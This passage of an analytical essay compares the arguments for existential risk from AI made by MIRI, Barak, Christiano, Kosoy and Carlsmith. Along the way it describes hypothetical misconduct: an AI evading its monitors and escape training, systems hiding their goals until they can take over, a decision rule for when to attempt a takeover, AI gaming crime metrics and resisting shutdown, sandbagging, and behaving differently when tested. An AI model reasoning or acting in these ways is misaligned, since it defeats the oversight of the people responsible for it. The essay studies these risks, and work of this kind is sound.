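As evidence, she cited the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI that a company sets to think for sixteen hours overnight. During the run, Sable works out how to change itself to gain new skills, thinks in ways its monitors can't follow, and finds a way past its training against escape. MIRI's *Resources for Part II* says the story "isn't a prediction". Harms says Sable was deliberately given little ability to improve itself until after it controls the planet. Another commenter added that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but were less able to act on them.

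Collier answered this well by asking why researchers would have learned nothing useful from earlier models' failures if Sable is just a more extreme version of those models. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares list many real cases in which AI systems got round their safeguards, so people should expect another such failure. Collier pointed out that supervision has often worked too. She thought most of the failures she knew of came from developers' carelessness or commercial incentives, and that developers had fixed them or could have.

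Most of the argument in *AGI Ruin* would remain without the fast takeoff. Yudkowsky writes in item 15 only that fast gains "seem likely", and his points about training in safe conditions and problems that appear late do not depend on speed. But without a fast takeoff, he would lose his reason for expecting many safeguards to break at about the same time. If progress were slower, they might break one by one, and researchers could repair some before others failed. MIRI could still argue that the danger is serious, but its case for near-certain extinction would be weaker.

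The result is different if the gap is removed but the fast takeoff stays. Suppose AI became superhuman within a week but still could not defeat humanity. Collier suggests this might happen because the biological engineering in MIRI's scenarios may need many slow laboratory experiments, however intelligent the designer is. People could then study the system, switch it off and try again. Most of the danger would disappear, at least until some AI overcame the obstacle. The gap is therefore more central to MIRI's position than the speed of takeoff.

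By the end of the exchange, the two sides had moved closer together. Collier conceded that MIRI's case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but she could not see how it was certain. Someone who appears to be Harms replied, agreeing that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain".

MIRI's argument also doesn't require a single winner, as Bostrom's route to extinction does. In a passage that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day to strike. Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

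### Would smaller failures teach researchers enough?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, raises a related objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat differences of degree as binary. AI systems pass human ability at different times in different skills, so he doesn't expect them to become superhuman at a single moment. He had already denied in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that there would be a discrete "AGI moment". He also argues that as AI improves, people will have better AI to help them with defence and with research on controlling it. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back.

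Barak also retells the story of Bob, this time with many generations of Bobs, each given somewhat more responsibility than the last. The first would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and one might eventually run a real town and then a province. Barak thinks the last Bob is very unlikely to take everyone by surprise, because all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He expects failures of growing size, and says that if humanity loses, it will have "had many shots and missed them all".

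Yudkowsky replied that people can learn from their failures on one side of the gap, while on the other "failure kills the observer". Even if progress across the gap is smooth, they still have to apply what they learned on the first side to the second.

He is right that gradual change can still include a point of no return, but this does not show that people will probably fail when they cross it. As one participant in the discussion pointed out, a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. MIRI's best answer is the story of Bob, because power changes what an untrustworthy agent can gain by misbehaving. The difference between Before and After therefore affects the behaviour people most need to predict.

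Another commenter on Barak's post stated the worry more precisely. Let X be the level of capability at which an AI can reliably hide that it is scheming, and Y the level at which AI systems could take over. Below X, researchers can catch schemers and study them. If Y is far above X, their methods have to keep working through a long stretch in which they catch none. The schemers they caught earlier were too clumsy to hide, and may differ from those that can. But if Y is below X, or only slightly above it, the growing failures Barak describes will appear in time. Slow progress changes neither level, but it gives researchers more time to find other ways to detect schemers.

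Barak doubts that a model would keep its goals hidden for several generations so that a later model could take over. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that a system succeeds if it tries to take over now, and w the chance that its goals eventually win if it waits. A system that cares only about those goals should try when

p > w.

Suppose p is 10 per cent. A model that expects its developers to replace it with one with different goals might put w at 2 per cent, so it should try now. Nine in ten such attempts would fail, which would give people a warning. If the model instead expects its successors to share its goals, it might put w at 60 per cent, so it should wait. Barak's forecast of visible failures therefore depends partly on whether successive models would be allies, which researchers can begin to investigate with existing models.

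Matthew Barnett, commenting on Harms's post, denied that there would be a critical try. He compared AI to genetic enhancement, where enhanced people might gradually come to hold most of the world's wealth and power, but nobody could point to the moment when someone built "the superhuman". He expects AI systems to take control just as gradually, while developers correct each model's faults in the next. Another commenter replied that Barnett was rejecting MIRI's premise rather than its reasoning, since no try is critical if people can contain every failure. A third thought people might pass the point of no return without warning, long before any AI seized power.

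Barak complains that no evidence of progress in alignment seems able to change the authors' minds, because all of it comes from Before. He asked what result from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. One commenter suggested models that almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete whole codebases or refuse proper requests. Such models would make the commenter more hopeful about current methods, but probably would not change their overall view. Lakatos would recognise this as a well-protected core. There is a reason for the protection, since a system that planned to rebel later might also do well on these measures. But it leaves MIRI's supporters with few observations that could prove them wrong while there was still time to benefit.

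Some of the failures that Barak predicted have now happened, giving people visible warnings before any fatal failure, as he expected. In a 2026 post, MIRI mentions "a series of rogue AI incidents", along with calls for a possible slowdown from AI companies' chief executives and over a thousand employees. The dispute is still over how much people can learn from these warnings about an AI that could defeat humanity.

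### A technical problem or an institutional one

Soares stressed institutions in his 2021 comments on Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI. For alignment to fail, it only had to be too hard to finish between one team getting a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He did not expect it to be "a feat of herculean difficulty", but he expected people to fumble through that period, more like the soldiers in *Catch-22* than those in *Saving Private Ryan*.

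Soares did not think that a smaller disaster would make people much more careful. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but answered that much smaller accidents at the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island nuclear plants had provoked a strong reaction. The 2026 calls for a slowdown are some evidence for Carlsmith's view, although calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

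The technical claim that alignment achieved in weak systems may not last in strong ones is a better candidate for the core of MIRI's argument than its low opinion of institutions. Even if every government and company agreed to wait for as long as researchers wanted, the technical problem would remain. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that having to get alignment right on the first critical try would threaten humanity even with unlimited time. If instead any company could align a superintelligence by following simple instructions, careless or malicious people could still do terrible harm with AI, but MIRI would lose its main reason to expect that the systems themselves would kill everyone. MIRI's low opinion of institutions leads it to predict that people will fail to solve the technical problem, which it already considers hard.

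MIRI's history fits this reading. According to MIRI (2025), it mainly researched how to build such systems safely from 2000 until about 2022, and has since turned to warning the public. It changed strategy because it thought the technical work was going too slowly, not because it decided that the problem had been institutional all along.

Collier makes a more damaging point about the core. She writes that Yudkowsky expected AI to have alien values in 2006, when he assumed programmers would design it by hand. He still expects this now that developers train neural networks whose workings they barely understand. Collier also says that he and Soares could have written the book's replies to common objections in 2008.

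Harms answers that some of the details have changed. Yudkowsky used to worry about near misses, such as an AI that valued love and happiness but not music or freedom. He now thinks developers will not get that close, and will instead produce goals that look roughly right in training but lead to very different outcomes outside it. In Lakatos's terms, MIRI has revised its protective belt and kept its core. That would count as progress if the revisions had led to successful new predictions, but Harms does not name any.

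MIRI's recent summaries also suggest which parts of its case it considers dispensable. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) lists five key points on MIRI's behalf: AI can go beyond human ability, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, building such a system would be lethally dangerous, and governments could prevent the catastrophe with strong enough policies. A fast takeoff is not among the five. The first critical try isn't named either, though the fourth point makes little sense if people can recover from a failure.

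In May 2026, MIRI wrote that if anyone builds a superhuman AI "using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe". This is milder than the book's title, and the condition about present methods is consistent with Yudkowsky's imagined textbook from the future. The reply, apparently by Harms, says that, as its author understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares both think a wiser and better-informed civilisation could and should build an aligned superintelligence.

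## Christiano: oversight fails gradually and influence-seeking systems spread

Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on the moment when an AI first becomes able to defeat humanity. Paul Christiano's best-known account mostly covers the years before that, when people have already given AI systems much of the work of running companies, police forces and armies. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

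In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe, which he expects to overlap in practice. In Part I, AI becomes very good at serving goals that people can measure, and people gradually lose their influence over everything else. In Part II, influence-seeking systems spread through society until a crisis lets them take control. He doubts that catastrophe will come from a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In both of his scenarios, people have failed at *intent alignment*, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In a comment on the post, he wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

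### Part I: AI serves what people can measure

Trial and error works well when someone can quickly measure the result. A campaign that wants someone's vote can test many messages and keep the ones that work, or model the voter and search for the words most likely to persuade him. Neither method helps much with deciding which candidate would create the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding why an action would have good results. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these and harder-to-measure goals, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for reaching the measurable ones.

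One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and reducing crime. If A is the number of crimes in a month and r is the share that victims report, the police record

R = r × A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 crimes a month and victims report half of them, or 500. The city trains an AI system to advise its police and scores the system on how far the number of reported crimes falls. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of all crimes and bring reports down to 450. A longer complaint form would prevent no crimes, but it would deter a fifth of the people who now report them and bring reports down to 400. The system therefore recommends the form.

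An official who notices can ban the form and add a second measure, such as a survey of how safe residents feel. The next version of the system then uses publicity to make people feel safer than they are. Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst tricks. Eventually the job becomes too complicated for them, and they need AI to design the measures and check the results. But developers train the checking system by trial and error too, and must score it on something measurable, such as whether officials like its reports. In Christiano's scenario, automated law enforcement ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.

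He expects the same pattern elsewhere. Investors who try to use their profits to change the world, for example, end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and experts can reasonably argue over whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that stops using the systems falls behind economically and militarily.

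Organisations chased bad targets long before machine learning. One commenter asked why AI should make this worse, since a general intelligence should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that AI in general need not work this way. Part I is therefore a forecast about machine learning in particular, and it would be wrong if developers found a good way to train systems on goals they cannot score.

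The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He argued that if people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose whatever control they had left. This is a good objection to the slow pace of Part I, and Christiano had already conceded some of it. He said that if somebody builds a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. He had described that short period in detail because he thinks it is the last in which people could prevent disaster.

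### Part II: training favours systems that seek influence

When developers repeatedly adjust a model to raise its score, they in effect search through a huge number of *policies*, or ways of turning observations into actions. Some policies might aim to gain influence. Once such a policy understands its situation well enough, it will score well, because developers give more work and trust to systems that do. A policy that simply does what the developers want will also score well, so the score does not distinguish between the two.

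Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers reach capable policies by modifying weaker ones, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to earn a good score. This only partly reassures Christiano, because if the system still has a slightly wrong idea of its goal, making it a little more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as correcting the idea would. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

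Testing can make things worse. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. Rare influence-seekers can also become common without any plan to do so. Let s be the share of all AI systems' influence that influence-seekers hold. Suppose that in each round of retraining and replacement their influence grows by a factor g relative to everyone else's, and that screening removes a fraction d of it. Then the odds s/(1 − s) change in each round by the factor

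g × (1 − d).

If influence-seekers start with 1 per cent and g is 1.1, they hold more than half after 49 rounds without screening. If g is 1.5, they need only 12. To stop their share from growing, screening has to remove about 9 per cent of their influence per round when g is 1.1, and a third when g is 1.5. This simple model shows what Christiano's argument depends on, though it is not his. He compares attempts at suppression to immune systems, and says they work only while the people or machines doing the screening understand more than the systems they screen. As influence-seekers become cleverer, screening removes a smaller share of their influence. People can automate the screening, but training may then produce influence-seekers among the screeners.

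At first these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a police system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. People learn from these failures, but if they are good at stopping small ones, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into a large response.

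The danger becomes much greater once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. During a war or a major cyberattack, rebelling might become a better option than waiting for many systems, so they could all rebel in the same week without coordinating. When a few systems misbehave, the crisis deepens, which gives others an opportunity to rebel and exposes them to unfamiliar conditions in which they can fail. Christiano also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order, nobody carries it out, and their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

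Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the most influential systems would lose the most from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He argued that humanity might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI risk, replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without much coordination. Dai thinks today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they would gain nothing. Ngo answered that coordination would be hard for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. Ngo's objection makes a sudden collective failure less certain, but AI systems that kept the peace among themselves could still shut humans out.

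### The systems in Part I are agents too

Part I describes many systems that plan, lie and manipulate, and Christiano writes that millions of optimizers would oppose any large attempt to fix the problem. Yet readers often take Part I to be about narrow or passive tools that do their jobs too literally, with real agents appearing only in Part II. A 2020 summary of the discussion on LessWrong made roughly this distinction, and a commenter corrected it.

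A Vox journalist read the first story as one of human irrelevance, and Shulman complained that Christiano's wording hid the fact that AI would end up controlling the armed forces. Christiano admitted in his comments that he had given people the wrong idea. He counts control of the military as a central example of "influence", and he agreed that robot armies are an important part of Part II. He did not expect robots to start killing people early in Part I, because developers could prevent that fairly easily, for instance by training systems to avoid actions whose results would look bad on video. But he thought the videos would still look fine after people had lost control.

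In a later clarification, Christiano called the catastrophic versions of Part I a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he considers the main way the problem becomes permanent. In Part I, the bad goals come from people training systems on poor measures, while in Part II they arise during training regardless of what developers measure. Christiano does not think the two can always be clearly separated.

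### What Christiano accepts from Yudkowsky, and what he rejects

Three years later, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* listed nineteen points of agreement with Yudkowsky and twenty-seven of disagreement. Christiano accepts more of MIRI's case than his 2019 stories might suggest. He agrees that there will be a first critical try. He also thinks there is a good chance that catastrophe will be an abrupt "coup" with little opportunity for resistance, and complains that people keep replacing this prospect with duller ones. He expects that no signal will force developers to solve alignment in time, because they can probably build valuable products without solving it. The agreements also include the main mechanism of Part II, which is that at some level of capability, AI systems with a very wide range of motives would all behave well in training to keep their influence.

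Christiano rejects most of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that people will be unprepared. He argues that researchers already have small models of alignment failure to experiment on, and that they know they do not yet meet their standards for understanding a model's internal workings. Yudkowsky worries that deception will hide later problems, but Christiano replies that people can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die anyway, and if they solve it, they can study the other problems. This argument works only if researchers can tell that they have solved deception, which MIRI doubts.

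Christiano thinks developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so training doesn't have to carry good behaviour across a drastic leap from low intelligence to high. He finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds even less plausible than those about the speed of takeoff. In his view, AI will contribute to AI research much as people do, a little at first and then more, so "smart enough to improve itself" is not a crucial threshold. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research greatly too.

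He also objects to MIRI's use of human evolution as a warning. Because developers can shape training deliberately, he prefers a comparison with animal breeding. Christiano thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and obedience, people would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour. The breeding might stop working only far beyond current human abilities.

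Finally, he rejects the idea of a *pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's term for a drastic step like burning all GPUs. Aligned systems could reduce the danger in smaller ways, by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. A company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly treat it as a threat to their existence.

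### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, wrote a critical review of the list in 2023. She agrees with Christiano that Yudkowsky is often overconfident. But she argues that much of the disagreement comes from their different views of takeoff, and that Christiano underrates the chance of a fast one.

Her most interesting argument borrows Christiano's own model of growth. If x is the level of technology and progress feeds on itself, then

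dx/dt = k × x², which gives x = 1 / (k × (T − t)).

The curve is smooth, but x becomes infinite at time T. Christiano also treats a change of technological paradigm as a switch to whichever of two smooth curves is higher. Kosoy combines the two ideas. On the first curve, AI helps researchers in ordinary ways, and on the second, engineers have designed AI specifically to improve itself. Suppose k is 1 on the first curve and 10 on the second, and the second overtakes the first in year 10, when x on the first curve is ten years from becoming infinite. The level of technology does not jump at the crossing, but progress becomes ten times faster, so x becomes infinite in one year instead of ten.

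Kosoy also argues that Christiano cannot assume training will weed out systems that hide their abilities, because an AI might fail on purpose at tasks for which developers have little training data. Some of his hopes rest on breaking a task into small steps that people can check one at a time, as they would check a proof. She thinks most reasoning is not like a proof, because following it can require learning a new way of looking at the subject. She also says it is not obvious that AI would speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up AI research, where goals may be much easier to specify.

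Christiano can answer the two-curve argument. When the curves cross, the first system on the new curve is no more capable than the last one on the old curve, so researchers would still see weak versions of the problem before strong ones. They would have much less time to study the weak versions, but Christiano had already written that the world could go from large effects to unrecognisable change within months.

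Kosoy also repeats Yudkowsky's point that if a rocket's designers have overlooked something, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel, so people should be very worried about what they don't know. Christiano could agree, since he too thinks there is a good chance of disaster. But he disputes that disaster is nearly certain, and engineers find many of their oversights by testing rockets with nobody on board.

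Events have supported Kosoy on another question. Christiano had argued that imitation of human thought might be economically competitive when AI transformed the world, which could make AI easier to align. Kosoy warned that developers would later train imitative models by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn reward, and that this would remove whatever safety came from imitation. Christiano now names this kind of training as a main source of danger.

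### The same failure inside one company

Christiano has become much more worried since 2023. In an interview that year, he gave a 15 per cent chance that what he had earlier called a singularity would happen by 2030, which Dwarkesh Podcast's *Preventing an AI takeover* calls "relatively modest timelines". According to Patel (2026) in *We could be 12 months away from AIs*, by November 2026 he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down.

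The setting has also changed. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then increase the number and quality of the researchers. Six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario Christiano gave in the interview, in which a swarm of rogue agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government.

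This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the broad, slow deployment Christiano described in 2019. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing. That is fair about the dynamics, but it understates how much less time society now has to notice and respond.

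In 2019 Christiano said he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that arose within a system through selection and chance, and less about systems that sought influence to achieve a goal they had been given. He now emphasises that developers train agents to maximise reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks. He thinks recent incidents suggest that the danger is more than theoretical.

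In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports this along with his call to slow down immediately. Christiano had predicted in 2019 that influence-seekers would game any test of whether they seemed nice. But this behavior does not show that today's systems seek influence, because a system pursuing only a high score would also give evaluators what they were looking for, as in Part I.

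### Removing one claim at a time

Both stories depend on a failure of intent alignment. An AI that really tried to do what the police chief wanted would point out that the longer form had only hidden crime. Christiano accepts that AI would still bring other dangers without this failure, and some writers think competition alone could cause a catastrophe, but he treats those as separate problems.

Without influence-seeking, Part II no longer holds and Part I is weaker. People might still lose track of what their institutions were doing, perhaps for a long time. But if the systems did not try to keep their power, people who discovered the false crime figures would have a much better chance of fixing the problem. Christiano has also said that fear of AI killing everyone should come only from goals that arise inside the system. His expectation of a permanent loss of control therefore depends heavily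 on influence-seeking, though he has changed his mind about what is most likely to produce it.

Slow takeoff belongs to the protective belt of Christiano's case for danger. In *What failure looks like*, he says that if AI develops fast enough, the basic problems remain "essentially the same" but occur inside one laboratory, as they do in his 2026 scenario. Slow takeoff matters more to his case for hope, because people need time to learn from failures.

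The 2026 scenario leaves little of that time. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Part I gives a reason to doubt that they will. Developers can measure gains in capability far more easily than gains in alignment, and by Christiano's own account, AI is best at pursuing what people can measure.

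## Carlsmith: six premises multiplied together

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case into six premises, estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. Christiano's stories of how AI systems could take control don't include a probability for each step. Carlsmith, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, arrived at about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad criticises the argument from power-seeking and calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation of it.

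### APS systems and the six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*, after three properties that they combine: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. *Agentic planning* means the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means this model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could judge, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

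AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but it models only the Go board and so has no strategic awareness. A thermostat doesn't plan. Writing an excellent business plan on request is not enough to qualify a language model, because it may not be choosing its words to achieve any objective. Carlsmith requires only that an APS system act enough like a planner for people to predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It doesn't have to maximise a utility function or have simple, constant goals.

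Carlsmith worries about systems whose flawed objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended. He calls a system *practically aligned* if it would not do this in any situation it actually meets once deployed. A system with bad goals can therefore be practically aligned if it never meets a situation in which it would act on them.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
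|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Practically aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
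| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith has the most doubt about the third and fifth premises. He expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he thinks developers might be able to remove most unwanted power-seeking fairly easily by training against it. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many misaligned systems before release, unless they actively deceive their testers, which he regards as a fairly specific kind of behaviour. He doubts the fifth premise because people might still recover from a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

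Carlsmith warned readers not to take the total too seriously. His lowest and highest estimates for the premises gave results from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 per cent, without publishing new numbers for the six premises. Small changes would have been enough, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first three premises and five to each of the next two increases the total from 5.1 to 10.1 per cent.

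Carlsmith's newest estimate, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), is a vaguer "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's future. He gives no end date or list of premises, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the 5 per cent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who both reviewed the report, suspected that its format had lowered its final estimate. They had in mind what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone splits a prediction into many steps, gives each step too low a probability, and multiplies the probabilities into a very small number.

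One cause is a reluctance to sound too sure. If each of six premises deserves a probability of 95 per cent, the product is about 74 per cent. A cautious person who gives each one 80 per cent instead will get about 26 per cent.

It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each step towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a careless world and a 10 per cent chance in a careful one. At the outset, each step looks 50 per cent likely, and multiplying the six together gives less than 2 per cent. But if one step happens, the world is probably careless, which raises the chance of the next step to 82 per cent. The chance that all six happen is therefore about 27 per cent. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they should already allow for this, but they do so only if he fully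 imagined a world that had failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage and considered what else would be true of it.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so.

Carlsmith lists all three problems in the report. To check for the first two, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also rewrote it in positive form, so that readers would estimate the chance that things go well. He admitted that these checks proved little, because he was already used to thinking with the original six premises. He suggested adding a percentage point or two to allow for catastrophes that do not fit those six.

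Carlsmith defended the method at more length in the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that a 5 per cent risk meant being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which he thought was far too high. Carlsmith replied that not dividing a claim into premises has its own danger, since it can hide how many separate things must go wrong. Another participant doubted that six-step arguments ever produced great insight, and said that Bostrom did not seem to use them. Carlsmith answered that *Superintelligence* can easily be read as such an argument, though without probabilities.

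Another participant noted that good forecasters often break questions down in this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Conversely, a writer who lists many routes to disaster, each not too improbable, can make disaster seem almost certain.

Carlsmith also predicted that people who rejected his total would reject his numbers for the premises. Soares is a good example, since he got about 77 per cent even with the three-premise version, and thought that was probably a little low. Both men used the same three premises, so the number of steps cannot explain such a large gap between their estimates. The fallacy may well have lowered Carlsmith's estimate somewhat, but his disagreement with Soares is mostly about AI itself.

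### Lifland's board game

Carlsmith asks how humanity might suffer a catastrophe, but Eli Lifland, another forecaster who reviewed the report, thinks it would often be better to ask how humanity could reach safety. Strategy board game players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. The equivalent for AI would be a stable situation in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity.

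Suppose thirty organisations can each deploy such a system. Someone who pictures one of them might put the chance that its system causes a catastrophe at 3 per cent and feel reassured. But humanity is safe only if all thirty avoid catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is

0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40,

which leaves a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. Independence makes the example more alarming than it should be, because developers who use the same methods will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the risk would stay at 3 per cent.

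Lifland accepted that both questions must give the same answer if people reason perfectly. But he thought that in practice Carlsmith's question leads people to imagine one system and forget how many actors have to behave well. They may also hesitate to give the very high probabilities that such a situation warrants.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would be too broad, because he would have to consider human misuse of AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a situation in which no actor deploys a disempowering system. Lifland answered that even a study limited to obvious catastrophes would benefit from asking which situations are stable.

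Lifland has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Carlsmith does mention the large number of actors when he explains his fourth premise, but his positive version of the argument does not solve the problem. He produced it by negating the premises one at a time, so a reader can work through it without ever describing a safe world. Neither man had evidence of how much this distorts people's estimates.

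### What the definitions leave out

Carlsmith's total of 5 per cent covers only catastrophes that AI systems cause by seeking power against their designers' intentions. It excludes a dictator using perfectly obedient AI to rule the world for ever, and a catastrophe caused by badly designed systems that never sought power. It also excludes catastrophes caused by power-seeking systems that lack one or more of the three APS properties.

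In Christiano's police example, if the AI hid crimes but never tried to gain power or avoid correction, Carlsmith would not count the result in his estimate, however bad it was.

Carlsmith draws the line there because a system that doesn't seek power can do great harm but won't resist when people try to stop it, so he finds it hard to see why they would fail to correct the problem before it became existential. He compares it with a nuclear accident, where contamination spreads and is difficult to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the cleanup. This is a plausible view about which catastrophes are most likely, but his definitions build it into the calculation before he assigns any probabilities, so the 5 per cent doesn't cover the whole risk from AI. He says the figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI.

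### Does a list of probabilities have a hard core?

Lakatos's researchers decide to hold their core fixed, whereas Carlsmith gives no premise a probability above 95 per cent and invites readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. His argument could still have a core, because someone can be unsure of a claim and committed to it. An astronomer in 1850 could have given Newton's law of gravitation a probability of 95 per cent and yet decided to explain every odd orbit by an unseen planet. A core consists of the claims people would revise last, which cannot be identified from Carlsmith's six probabilities.

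In the forum discussion, Carlsmith came close to applying the removal test to his own argument when he asked which premises could be false even if a power-seeking catastrophe happened by 2070. His main candidates were the premises about strong incentives and the difficulty of alignment, though he did not think such cases made up more than about half the risk. He thought almost any such catastrophe would make the last three premises true.

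Those three premises pass the test mostly because they are stages of the conclusion, which doesn't make them the core of the argument. AI systems could hardly disempower all of humanity without first doing a trillion dollars of damage, for instance. The real support comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals have reason to seek power. Without it, a flawed objective would be much like any other engineering fault, and people could probably correct it.

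Carlsmith writes that confusion about concepts such as agency is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He keeps these concepts anyway, because it isn't obvious to him that the argument can do without them. He is much less attached to other parts of the traditional case, and his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, a single dominant AI or the date 2070. The best candidate for his core commitment is therefore the causal route from planning, through power-seeking, to human disempowerment.

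Carlsmith may be least willing to give up the practice of breaking an argument into parts, but this is a way of working, closer to Lakatos's positive heuristic than to a hard core. He told his critics that he would probably prefer a world in which people put rough probabilities on their premises more often. Open Philanthropy also wanted its research to let a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff either be persuaded or show them where they were wrong, and numbered premises suit that purpose well. However, Carlsmith gave his 2025 estimate without multiplying probabilities, while continuing to write about power-seeking.

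### From estimating the risk to reducing it

In 2021 Carlsmith asked how likely a catastrophe was. In February 2025 he turned to what people would have to do to prevent one, and began a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. He had published ten by March 2026.

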